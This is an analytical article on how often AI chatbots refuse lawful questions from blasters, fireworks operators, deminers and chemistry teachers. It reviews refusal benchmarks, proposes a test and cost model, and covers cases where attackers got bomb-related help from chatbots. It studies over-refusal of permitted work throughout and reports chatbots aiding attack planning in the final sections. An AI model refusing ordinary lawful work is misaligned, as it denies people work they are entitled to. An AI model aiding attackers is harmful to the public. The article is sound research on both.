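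In a smaller experiment on five models, the team varied the instructions a model receives before the user's question. One version described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. The two Anthropic models tested still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt. This fits the evidence that an unverified claim to be a professional does little to get a model to answer.

However, refusal rates in biology are a poor proxy for those in blasting. Developers have worked especially hard to prevent biological weapons, so refusals there may be unusually common. Weidener and colleagues assigned danger levels from official lists of proteins and organisms, and they acknowledge that experts would have to judge whether each refusal of a borderline prompt was right. They also queried the models through programming interfaces and told them to act as a computational biology assistant. A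 blaster using an ordinary chatbot app would be using a model with different instructions and perhaps different filters.

### Questions written by veterans

Of these occupations, munitions disposal is the closest to what an existing test covers. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) used 221 questions that US Army veterans had written without AI help. The main writer had served in the Special Forces for 20 years. The questions had to be realistic, common in military work and likely to trigger a refusal.

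The team put the questions to 31 publicly available models. DeepSeek R1 answered the largest share, 66.7%, and GPT-5 Nano the smallest, 1.5%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest rate of outright refusal, 98.2%.

The researchers separated outright refusals from deflections, in which a model changes the subject or gives only a generic reply. They also counted blank responses and statements that the model lacked the information as separate categories. MiniMax M2 refused 70% of the questions outright and deflected another 21%, which a count of refusals alone would have missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 34%, deflected 7% and returned nothing for 13%, probably because a filter intervened.

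Their method may still have missed some evasive replies. A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and a judge model examined only the responses that contained one. A vague reply with no such phrase would apparently have counted as an answer. The team had tried using the judge model alone, but it often marked full answers as refusals because the military content triggered its safety training.

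The veterans deliberately chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the answer rates do not describe ordinary military work. If one in 20 of a soldier's questions on a typical day were that sensitive, a model that refused only those would refuse 5% of the day's questions. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and benefits from evidence that general-purpose models serve soldiers badly. Their affiliation doesn't show that the counts are wrong, but it is a reason to want an outside replication.

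The test has no matched dangerous questions, so a high answer rate could reflect good judgement or a lack of safeguards. The published rates also combine all 221 questions, with no separate figure for disposal work. A humanitarian deminer's questions would be milder than many that a soldier would ask.

In the same study, three AI models wrote variations on the veterans' questions, and the team kept the best 1,500. Models that answered more of the original questions usually answered more of the variations too, with correlations above 0.9. But all 31 models tested answered a larger share of the variations than of the originals. GPT-4.1, for example, answered 12.5% of the veterans' questions and 47.3% of the AI-written ones. A test of other occupations that uses AI-written questions may therefore rank models correctly but make refusals look much rarer than they are.

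### Why company-wide averages miss small occupations

A model's refusal rate in one subject is a poor guide to its rate in another, so a blaster's refusal rate can't be estimated from a biologist's. Amazon Nova Pro refused 91% of the veterans' questions, but none of RefusalBench's benign biology prompts and only 1% of its dual-use prompts. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the benign protein prompts and no more than 7% of onepot's benign synthesis requests. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the same protein prompts and none of the synthesis requests. The tests differ in wording and scoring, but gaps this large probably reflect the subjects as well.

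Averaging over all subjects makes the problem harder to see. Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, says more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, its term for passing a blocked request to an older model. In the model's safety report, Anthropic also describes "very low rates of over-refusal" on harmless prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

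Outside testers reported much higher rates in particular subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly in science. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's because most people ask about other things, so a model can constantly fail a biologist and still work normally in the great majority of sessions. A fallback gives the user an answer from the older model, so it hinders the user less than a complete refusal.

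The overall refusal rate is an even poorer measure of refusals for blasters than for biologists, because there are so few blasters. Each occupation adds its share of all queries multiplied by its own refusal rate, so a trade that sends one query in 100,000 can add at most 0.001 percentage points. That would move Anthropic's published rate for its newer classifier system from 0.050% to 0.051%. Even if a hundred trades of that size had every query refused, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

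Checking a random sample of conversations would not help much. Anthropic tested an earlier classifier on 5,000 ordinary conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 concerned blasting, a sample of that size would have only about a 5% chance of including even one. Finding 200 would require sampling about 20 million conversations.

Companies could search their logs for blasting terms, which would be far more efficient, but users who gave up after an early refusal would have left few messages to find. SSP-Bench reports average false refusal rates that differ by topic, at 16.3% for hate and discrimination and 3.3% for illegal activities. Such a breakdown helps only if the topics are narrow enough. Refusals of lawful quarry questions could go unnoticed in the average for a category such as weapons, where most messages come from people with different purposes. The practical solution is to ask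 people in each occupation for their questions and test those.

### A test for explosives work

The test questions should come from both licensing syllabuses, which set out what regulators expect an operator to know, and work logs, which record events such as a neighbour's complaint, a late delivery or a firework that failed to go off. Both are needed because syllabuses alone would produce questions that sound like an exam, and logs alone would miss rare emergencies, when a quick answer might matter most. Teachers could draw on lesson plans and risk assessments, and clearance teams on their standing procedures.

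Practitioners should turn these records into questions in their own words, because the military study suggests that models refuse AI-written versions less often. They should leave out names, sites and details of explosives stores, which could help a thief. Testing a random sample of the records would give an estimate of how often models refuse questions from ordinary work. Testing a second set, made up of questions that practitioners expect models to refuse, would show where the problems are worst. Testers should never combine the two sets of results, because that would repeat the main difficulty in interpreting the veterans' questions.

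Before any model is tested, a panel should decide which questions deserve an answer and state the standard it used. Most safety questions would be easy to judge. For operating questions, the panel could make two decisions, one for an anonymous user and one for a user whose licence the company has checked. Questions that divide the panel should be grouped separately. Formulation questions need a separate score, since many refusals of them would be correct.

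Each lawful question would then need a dangerous version with the same setting, length and trade vocabulary, but with a request that only someone planning harm would make. This follows the matched design of Weidener and colleagues, who also checked that the danger level could not be inferred from prompt length or technical keywords. Specialists with suitable clearance should write the dangerous versions and keep them private, as they did with their 15 clearly dangerous prompts. Graders would need to establish only whether a model refused, so its answers would not need to be published.

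The other companion would remove the explosives and leave the rest of the question intact. Pile driving also shakes nearby houses, so a tester could ask what to review after it came close to a vibration limit. If a model answers this but refuses the question about blasting, the mention of explosives probably caused the refusal. If it refuses both, it may be reluctant to give engineering advice in general. This comparison would help developers decide what to fix, but none of the three tests from 2026 includes it.

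Testers should use the ordinary apps that a small contractor would use, as well as the programming interface. They should ask each question alone, then with a plain statement of the user's job, and should also ask a smaller sample as part of a longer conversation about the same site. They should record the model's version and settings and, when the service reveals it, whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. Without these records, a company that updated one part of its system could not tell whether the change had helped.

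People from the trade should grade the answers, because a general reader might not notice that a helpful-looking reply had left out anything about the charges. The graders should work without knowing which model wrote an answer, and use these categories:

| Grade | What the user received |
|---|---|
| Full | Everything needed for the question, with suitable warnings |
| Partial | Some useful information, with something important withheld |
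| Refused | An explicit refusal, an evasive reply or a blocked response |
| Not known | A statement that the model lacks the information |
| Wrong | An answer with a mistake that could matter on site |

If a combined score gave each partial answer half a mark, a model that half-answers every question would score the same as one that fully answers half the questions and refuses the rest. The blaster could plan around the second model by learning which subjects it avoids. The "wrong" grade is essential because a confident mistake about a misfire could injure someone, whereas a refusal would at least send the crew to the manufacturer. Without that grade, a model that answered every question, even when it was wrong, would look like the most helpful one.

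Running 200 questions five times on each of ten models would produce 10,000 answers per occupation. At two minutes each, grading them by hand would take more than 330 hours. Practitioners could instead grade a random 1,000, which would take about 33 hours. If an AI judge agreed closely with the practitioners on that sample, testers could use it to grade the rest.

The agreement check would have to be thorough, because judges with similar training can agree and still be wrong. Weidener and colleagues' main judges rarely disagreed about whether a response was a refusal. In the smaller experiment, however, one replacement judge labelled 58% of its assigned responses empty or irrelevant, and a manual check found that those responses contained substantial technical content. In the military study, three AI judges agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, but no one had compared them with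 human graders.

### How many questions the test would need

Suppose a model refuses 20 of 200 lawful questions from blasters. The observed false refusal rate is 10%, but another 200 questions from the same records would probably give a slightly different result. The Wilson interval, which Weidener and colleagues also used, gives a reasonable range for the underlying rate. For an observed proportion *p*, a sample of *n* questions and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval is:

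[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Putting in *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 200 gives an interval from 6.6% to 14.9%. That is precise enough to distinguish a serious problem from a negligible one, but not to detect a small improvement. Other results would give these ranges:

| Refusals | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
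| 20 of 200 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13.3% to 28.9% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 8.3% to 12.0% |

The third row matters if the 200 questions are half safety questions and half operating questions. All 20 refusals might fall on the operating questions, so that the refusal rate is 0% for safety questions and 20% for operating questions. The overall rate of 10% would then describe neither class, just as a company-wide average does not describe blasters. Testers who want to report the classes separately need enough questions in each class, not just in total.

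Asking each question five times is worthwhile because a model may answer on one occasion and refuse on another. A blaster who gets a refusal two times in five has a different problem from one who never gets an answer. But 200 questions asked five times do not provide the same information as 1,000 different questions. If *m* is the number of runs and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same question, the effective sample size is approximately:

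*n* × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 answers would provide about as much information as 238 independent ones. An observed rate of 10% would then have an interval of 6.8% to 14.5%, barely narrower than the interval from a single run. Writing more questions would improve precision much more than repeating the same ones.

Weidener and colleagues give an interval of 27.6% to 39.6% for Claude Opus 4.6's refusal rate on benign prompts. They count 47 prompts, each asked five times, as 235 separate observations. If the model always gave the same kind of response to the same prompt, the effective sample would be 47 and the interval would widen to about 22% to 48%. The gap between Grok at 3% and Kimi at 91% is far too large for this to matter, but smaller differences between models are less certain.

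Comparing occupations takes a fairly large sample. If the true refusal rates were 10% for fireworks operators and 20% for blasters, 200 questions from each group would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At that size, all five occupations would need 1,000 lawful questions, plus their companions. Detecting a difference between 10% and 12% would take thousands of questions per occupation, which small trades might struggle to supply.

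Comparing two versions of a model is easier, because you can ask both the same questions. Suppose the old version refuses 20 of 200 questions and the new one refuses those same 20 plus 12 more. If the versions were equally likely to refuse, all 12 changes would go in the same direction only about once in 2,000 trials. This is evidence of a real change, even though the confidence intervals for the two refusal rates overlap. Judged by the majority of its five responses to each RefusalBench prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused.

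## Putting a cost on a false refusal

When a chatbot wrongly refuses a blaster's question, the blaster may lose the two minutes it takes to open a manual, or a day waiting for a supplier to call back. A yearly cost for a whole trade comes from multiplying four numbers:

annual cost = *N* × *q* × *f* × *L*

*N* is the number of people who use a chatbot for their work, *q* is the number of questions each of them asks per year that deserve an answer, *f* is the false refusal rate, and *L* is the average loss per refusal. For explosives work, headcounts give a rough upper limit for *N*. Nobody has published measurements of *q*, *f* or *L*.

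After a false refusal, people spend time finding the answer elsewhere, perhaps after arguing with the model. If they give up and guess, their work may turn out worse. For example, a blast may leave boulders too big for the crusher. They may also miss a safety warning that the answer would have contained. Some will stop asking the model, and so lose the answers it would have given.

People who stop asking need a separate term, because they run into no more refusals. If *K* people have stopped, and *V* is what an average answer would have been worth to them, the formula becomes:

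annual cost = *N* × *q* × *f* × *L* + *K* × *q* × *V*

*N* now counts only the people who still ask.

### A worked example

Every input in this example is an assumption:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Workers who use a chatbot | 6,000 |
| Questions each worker asks in a year | 150 |
| Share refused | 10% |
| Time lost per refusal | 15 minutes |
| Value of an hour | $30 |

The workers would ask 900,000 questions a year and get 90,000 refusals. They would lose 22,500 hours, worth $675,000. Each refusal would cost $7.50, and each worker would lose a little under four hours a year.

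The 6,000 is close to the number of blasters and ordnance handlers in the United States, with some allowance for the self-employed. It is almost certainly too high for the number of users, since that would mean everyone in the trade consults a chatbot about three times a week. The 10% is a round number. In chemistry and biology, models have refused from almost none to more than 90% of benign requests.

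### How much time an answer saves

Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes a blaster or fireworks operator to find information that a chatbot refused to provide. The closest evidence comes from trials that measured how much time teachers saved by having an AI tool at all.

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 259 science teachers in 68 schools. One group used ChatGPT to prepare lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds, and the other avoided generative AI. In the last five weeks of the ten-week trial, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, 25.3 minutes less than the other group's 81.5. An expert panel that did not know how the teachers had made their materials found no difference in quality.

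If a teacher asked ten questions a week to get that saving, each answer saved about two and a half minutes. Using that figure in the example instead of 15 minutes cuts the annual cost from $675,000 to $112,500. But the teachers mostly asked for quiz questions and ideas for activities, which they could have done without. Blasters who need to know what a permit requires can't skip the question, so 15 minutes may be about right for some of them.

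The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* covers a newer trial, run in 86 schools in autumn 2025. Teachers of seven- to 11-year-olds who could use Aila, a planning tool built around England's national curriculum, spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation. Teachers who avoided it spent 3.3 hours, roughly 49 minutes more.

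The foundation rates this evidence highly, but the teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons, which makes the saving hard to explain. At 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two lessons, and Aila would have had to save almost half an hour on each, while the comparison group spent only about eight minutes preparing an average lesson. Teachers may have used Aila only for the lessons that took longest to plan. They also recorded their own time in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, which could have exaggerated the difference.

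Estimates without a comparison group are much higher. In the Walton Family Foundation's *The AI Dividend* (2025), American teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week, seven times the Aila figure. Their estimates covered various tasks, not just lesson preparation, and teachers who find AI useful are more likely to use it every week. A survey asking blasters how much time they lose to refusals would probably get inflated answers too.

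Neither trial found that AI made lessons better or worse, so most teachers probably lose time to a refusal rather than lesson quality. There is no equivalent evidence for blasting or fireworks, where guessing after a refusal could spoil a day's production.

### Where people turn after a refusal

The time lost depends on what else the person can consult. No study has followed people in these five occupations after a refusal, so this table is an inference from how they work:

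| Occupation | Likely next step | Who has the poorest substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mine and quarry blasters | The product manual, the supplier or a senior blaster | A contractor who works alone, outside the supplier's hours |
| Demolition crews | The project engineer or the written method for the job | A small firm that seldom uses explosives |
| Fireworks and stage-effects operators | The manufacturer's instructions or the lead operator | A volunteer crew on the evening of a show |
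| Munitions disposal teams | Standing procedures, the team leader or the operations office | A small local organisation with few technical staff |
| Chemistry teachers | A technician, a colleague or a textbook | The only science teacher at a rural school |

Many of these sources are better than a chatbot. A supplier's technician knows the product and may know the quarry. A clearance team has to follow its standing procedures whatever a chatbot says. A refusal might even be useful if it sends someone to the right person a few minutes sooner.

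Sole operators lose more from a false refusal because they have no colleague to ask. The manual covers the product, but not an awkward letter from a neighbour or an inspector's unfamiliar form. A rural teacher may be in a similar position. Schools in England can usually ring CLEAPSS, an advisory service for practical science, but a teacher elsewhere may have no equivalent. Schools also give teachers little direction on what to do when a chatbot is unhelpful. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman) reports that only 18% of 2,069 American teachers surveyed in 2026 had received formal guidance on AI from their administrators.

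An online chatbot's refusals don't affect deminers in the field who have no phone signal, because they can't use it there anyway. Refusals matter more back at base, where someone has a connection and is drafting a plan or translating a report. An open-weight model on a laptop would work in both places.

Other people will just use a search engine. *When AI Rejects Your Questions*, a post on the AI blog johnmarkbryson, describes a chatbot refusing to say whether anyone had published on a particular biology technique. The blogger found a suitable paper through Google Scholar, then asked the chatbot why it had refused, and decided the episode was "not a big deal". This is one person's experience, and the blogger had university access to journals, which a quarry contractor probably lacks.

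Switching to another chatbot is also easy for people who already use several. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers on this point, 82.4% used at least two AI models and 52.9% at least three. Content filtering was one of their most common frustrations. The team recruited mainly through technology forums, and about four in five respondents used AI chat daily or almost daily, so a blaster with one chatbot app on a phone may be much less inclined to switch.

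The second chatbot may also give worse answers. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modelled users' choices on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Proprietary models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. A blaster who switches may therefore lose only a minute but get a less reliable answer, which an estimate based only on time would leave out.

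### Partial answers and people who stop asking

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to rate chatbot responses. Each participant read a question and a motive for asking it, some harmless and some malicious, then saw a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal. The table shows how far ratings on seven-point scales moved relative to a full answer:

| Response | Helpfulness | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
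|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with related information | −2.79 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Partial answer | −1.42 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

Participants rated their willingness to use the chatbot again at about 5.5 after a full answer, so a direct refusal moved them from fairly likely to fairly unlikely to return. But they were playing roles and had no real work that depended on the answer. Only one of the study's 20 questions, in which a science teacher wants ideas for safe classroom experiments, comes close to the work of miners, pyrotechnicians or chemistry educators.

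Zheng and colleagues conclude that partial answers are the best way to refuse, but this is doubtful for explosives work because their partial answers were deliberately vague and did not admit to leaving anything out. A blaster who gets an open refusal knows to ring the supplier, but may think the matter is settled after a smooth, incomplete answer. Users like partial answers better, yet these could cost more than open refusals. A partial answer that stated what it had left out would avoid this problem, though users might like it less.

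The wording of a refusal may also affect whether people use the model again. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds. That is reasonable when the request is harmful, but if a model used the same wording for a false refusal, a licensed blaster would read a moral criticism of a routine question.

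None of this shows how many people stop. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, but such data record which answer a user preferred at the time, not whether the user asked fewer questions the following month.

The total loss depends heavily on how many workers give up on chatbots after a run of refusals. Suppose that 600 of the 6,000 workers in the example (10%) do so. Each loses the benefit of all 150 questions a year, worth $1,125 at $7.50 each, for a combined loss of $675,000. The remaining 5,400 lose $607,500 to refusals. The total is about $1.28 million, nearly twice the original figure. If those 600 moved to a different chatbot that answered them, the extra loss would be small.

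A company working only from its own logs would see refusals to 5,400 workers instead of 6,000 and conclude that the cost had fallen by a tenth, when it had risen.

### Whether the answer would have been right

The example also assumes that every refused answer would have been correct. When a model would have given a wrong answer, refusing saves the user from a mistake. Let *a* be the chance that the answer would have been right, *b* the gain from a right answer compared with the next best source, and *h* the loss from a wrong one. The average loss per refusal is then:

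*L* = *a* × *b* − (1 − *a*) × *h*

With *b* at $7.50, and assuming that a wrong answer costs $30 (an hour spent putting things right), the example changes like this:

| Chance that the answer is right | Loss per refusal | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $7.50 | $675,000 |
| 95% | $5.63 | $506,250 |
| 90% | $3.75 | $337,500 |
| 80% | $0 | $0 |
| 64% | −$6.00 | −$540,000 |

Below 80% accuracy, refusals save money. The break-even point is *h* ÷ (*b* + *h*), and *h* falls when people notice mistakes before acting on them. If they caught half at no cost, the average wrong answer would cost $15 and the break-even point would drop to about 67%.

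There is no published accuracy rate for questions about blasting or fireworks. The closest evidence comes from tests of laboratory safety. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. In the paper's latest version, from February 2026, the best model answered about 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. No model scored above 70% on identifying the hazards in a scenario, and the models did worse on chemistry than on biology or physics. They averaged 70% on naming common hazards and 53% on spotting what someone might do wrong.

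The hazard score measures how much of an expected list of hazards a model covers. The highest score in the test, 68%, means that the model missed about a third of the list, not that a third of its statements were false. A teacher could benefit from adding such a list to an existing risk assessment, but could miss something serious by using the list in place of the assessment. Longer answers tended to score better because they contained more guesses. The newest models in the test, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, came out in early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

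*ChEmREF* (2025) reports a similar result for emergency response. GPT-4o scored highest of six models, with 63.9%, on exams for people who deal with hazardous materials. The models did better on workplace safety and hazard communication than on technical topics. Entering 63.9% in the formula would make refusals look beneficial, but exam questions may be harder than the ones people ask at work, and GPT-4o is an old model.

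Newer models have had harder tests. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 756 questions that required a judgement from photographs, instrument readings or other laboratory evidence. Only a few of the questions concerned safety. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.8%. On a set of 100 questions, it scored 43.7%, compared with averages of 31.0% for five undergraduates and 45.9% for five participants with PhD-level training. A model with a low score may therefore still be the best source available to the user. A rural teacher with no specialist colleague, for example, might well get better advice on such a question from the model than from anyone at the school.

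Models seem to find checking single facts much easier than making overall judgements. *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 102 cases in which a laboratory's records supported a planned experiment, contradicted it or left something unresolved. The model's accuracy in telling these apart, averaged over the three outcomes, was 59.4%, compared with 33% for guessing. It asked for human clarification almost as often when the records were complete as when a crucial fact was missing. A system that checked each requirement against the records, and used a second model to review some cases, reached 70.8%. Models asked to check one quantity at a time were between 93.8% and 98.4% accurate.

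If blasting follows the same pattern, refusing a question about one clause in a permit would usually be a loss to the blaster, because the model would probably have answered correctly. Refusing to judge whether a whole site was ready would be a much smaller loss. GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes also included many needless requests for human review, which waste time but seldom hurt anyone, so they are less serious than a wrong "yes".

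### Accidents

The example so far leaves out accidents. There is no evidence that a refusal has contributed to one in any of these occupations, and accident records can't show whether refusals contribute to accidents.

The US Chemical Safety Board recorded 57 deaths, 227 serious injuries and 197 cases of substantial property damage from accidental chemical releases between April 2020 and July 2024, according to figures cited in Zhou and colleagues' laboratory study. That is about 13 deaths a year. The totals cover accidental chemical releases in general and don't separate out energetic materials or schools.

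Other official records have different gaps:

- The US mine safety regulator has a separate accident class for explosives, which makes its records the best starting point for blasters.
- The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates fireworks injuries each year, but most of those hurt are members of the public, so dividing by the number of professional operators would give a meaningless rate.
- Most landmine casualties are civilians, and a world total says little about the risk to a clearance team.
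- No American agency appears to publish a national count of injuries from school chemistry demonstrations.

A refusal can affect accidents only if it withholds correct advice that the person could not easily find elsewhere and that would have changed what they did. Better injury counts would not show whether a refusal met any of these conditions.

We can still calculate how large the effect would have to be. American agencies compare costs with risks to life by using the value of a statistical life, which is the total that people would pay for many small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. It is not the price of a particular person's life. The US health department bases its figures on studies of what individuals are willing to pay, according to its *Standard RIA Values 2026* (2026). The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year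 of 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024.

That is about 21 times the $675,000 in the example, so all the lost time is worth as much as preventing one death every 21 years. For a single refusal, $7.50 of lost time is equivalent to an extra risk of death of about one in 1.9 million. The next table adds different levels of risk to the cost of time:

| Change in the risk of death per refusal | Expected deaths a year | Total annual cost |
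|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $675,000 |
| 1 in 10 million higher | 0.009 | $802,800 |
| 1 in 1 million higher | 0.09 | $1,953,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 higher | 0.9 | $13,455,000 |
| 1 in 1 million lower | −0.09 | −$603,000 |

In the last row, refusals save lives on balance because they block more dangerous mistakes than useful warnings. That can't be ruled out, given how unevenly models have scored on hazard questions. An increase of one in 100,000 is hard to believe because it would mean almost one extra death a year among 6,000 workers, which accident investigators would probably have noticed. An increase of one in a million could go unnoticed, yet it would nearly triple the total.

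Injuries would add to these figures, and accidents in schools might too, depending on how an agency values a child's life. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, but it withdrew its guidance in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

### How much the inputs matter

Changing the other assumptions while leaving accidents out gives these totals:

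| Change to the example | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| None | $675,000 |
| 1,200 users instead of 6,000 | $135,000 |
| 50 questions a year instead of 150 | $225,000 |
| 2% refused instead of 10% | $135,000 |
| 40% refused | $2,700,000 |
| 5 minutes lost instead of 15 | $225,000 |
| An hour lost | $2,700,000 |
| All four low values together | $3,000 |
| 40% refused and an hour lost each time | $10,800,000 |

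Even with 40% of questions refused and an hour lost each time, the total cost is less than the value of one statistical life. The estimate therefore depends most on whether refusals make accidents more or less likely, which is also the input with the least evidence behind it.

A loss of $675,000 a year across a national trade is small for an AI company, and a modest improvement for all users would be worth more. But if refusals withhold useful safety warnings, the case for fixing them doesn't depend on how much time blasters save. The lowest-risk response to that uncertainty is to start with safety questions, where an answer is least likely to help an attacker and a missed warning would do the most harm.

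The averages also don't show how the loss is distributed. If 90% of blasters lost nothing because a supplier always answered the phone, the other 10% would each lose $1,125 a year, or 37.5 hours, which is about a week's work for a sole operator.

### Studies that would replace the assumptions

Usage logs could show how many questions people asked, what share were refused, and whether people then rephrased the question, gave up or did not return for a month. Logs can't measure the time lost because they don't record what people did after closing the app.

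A diary study could measure the time lost to refusals. Suppose 100 practitioners spent four weeks noting each question they asked a chatbot, the response, where they looked next and how long that took. At three questions a week and a 10% refusal rate, they would record about 120 refusals. If the time lost varied with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the average would be accurate to within about four minutes, or somewhat less precise if a few people received most of the refusals. The study should include people who have stopped using chatbots and record the questions they would have asked. It should also recruit extra sole operators, rural teachers and field staff, because a representative sample would contain too few of them.

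A randomised trial would be the best way to find out whether refusals make work worse. Blasters could complete harmless tasks, such as finding a storage rule, checking a delivery record or replying to a neighbour's complaint. For each task, researchers would randomly assign the participant a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal from the chatbot. Assessors who did not know which response a participant had received would grade the result. Researchers could also plant mistakes in some full answers to find out how often practitioners notice, and correct them afterwards. The trial would give estimates of both *h* and the time lost.

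No trial could measure deaths directly because, at an added risk of one in a million per refusal, refusals would cause an average of one extra death every 11 years across the whole trade in the example. Researchers could instead give practitioners written accounts of a site and count how many hazards they spot with and without the chatbot's help. Accident investigators could also start asking whether anyone consulted an AI model beforehand and, if so, whether it refused, answered correctly or got something wrong.

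## What the same refusals prevent

A refusal that delays a blaster by 15 minutes may also deny an attacker the help they needed. That benefit is harder to measure than the lost time, because police can search the phone of someone who set off a bomb, but nobody interviews the person who gave up after a refusal. The documented cases therefore show that attackers ask AI models about explosives and sometimes get answers, but not how many attacks refusals have stopped.

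### Attackers who consulted AI models

In January 2025 a US Army soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck full of fireworks outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the blast. Seven people had minor injuries and the hotel had almost no damage, according to Fortune (2025). Police said he had asked ChatGPT about a commercial explosive product, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The local sheriff, quoted by Police1, knew of no earlier US case of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the information was already public and ChatGPT had added warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

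The police account does not establish that the answers made the device possible or more powerful. Livelsberger was a Green Beret, a member of the Army's special forces, and probably knew more about weapons than most people who ask a chatbot about them. A display company might also ask the question about fireworks law before working in a new state. It is a safety question, and to refuse Livelsberger, ChatGPT would have had to refuse everyone who asked it.

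The Palm Springs case involved a more serious request. In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in California. The bomb killed him, injured other people and destroyed the building. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions, which is a question about formulation. He asked it almost four months before the attack, and three days later an alleged accomplice came to stay for two weeks. Prosecutors allege that the accomplice supplied chemicals and the two ran experiments in a garage.

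The department does not name the application or describe its answers, so it is unclear how much Bartkus learned from it. A refusal might have slowed him down, but he had months to look elsewhere and, if the allegations are true, a collaborator to help.

The most extensive evidence comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that members of both main factions said they had asked AI models about explosive devices, captured weapons and battlefield tactics. The factions had set up specialist units to question the models and pass the answers to commanders. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller groups of fighters.

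Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, and did not claim that AI had made any attack possible. The interviewees were recalling earlier events, and may have credited AI with improvements that came from practice or the foreign jihadists who trained them. Having spent money and effort on AI units, the group would also have had reason to believe they worked.

The interviewees described refusals as a nuisance they could manage, which is discouraging evidence about how well safeguards work against a trained organisation. But most of the AI use they described dates from 2024, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved considerably since then.

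Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that tracks extremists' use of technology, counts these among more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. Its report *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) links the full set to more than 70 deaths. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports the organisation's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The deaths are linked to AI only because the attackers used it, and many might have happened anyway.

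### A government test and a call for stronger safeguards

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok provided feasible information for planning attacks when the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested them covertly in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which reported the results that November, says that the information was not new, but that the chatbots assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

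GAO tested each chatbot once, so the results show that such a failure can happen, but not how often. The four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, still described the misuse of AI as a growing risk to the country.

Two weeks later, on 3 December, a coalition called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies asking for stronger safeguards. Twenty-one American prosecutors signed the letters. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that they want chatbots to withhold information that could facilitate gun violence, and to switch to a crisis response when someone combines an interest in firearms with violent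 or suicidal intent. Rewording the request should not switch that response off. The prosecutors also want people to review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or to mental health teams, and they want companies to publish their firearms policies in one place and keep auditing them.

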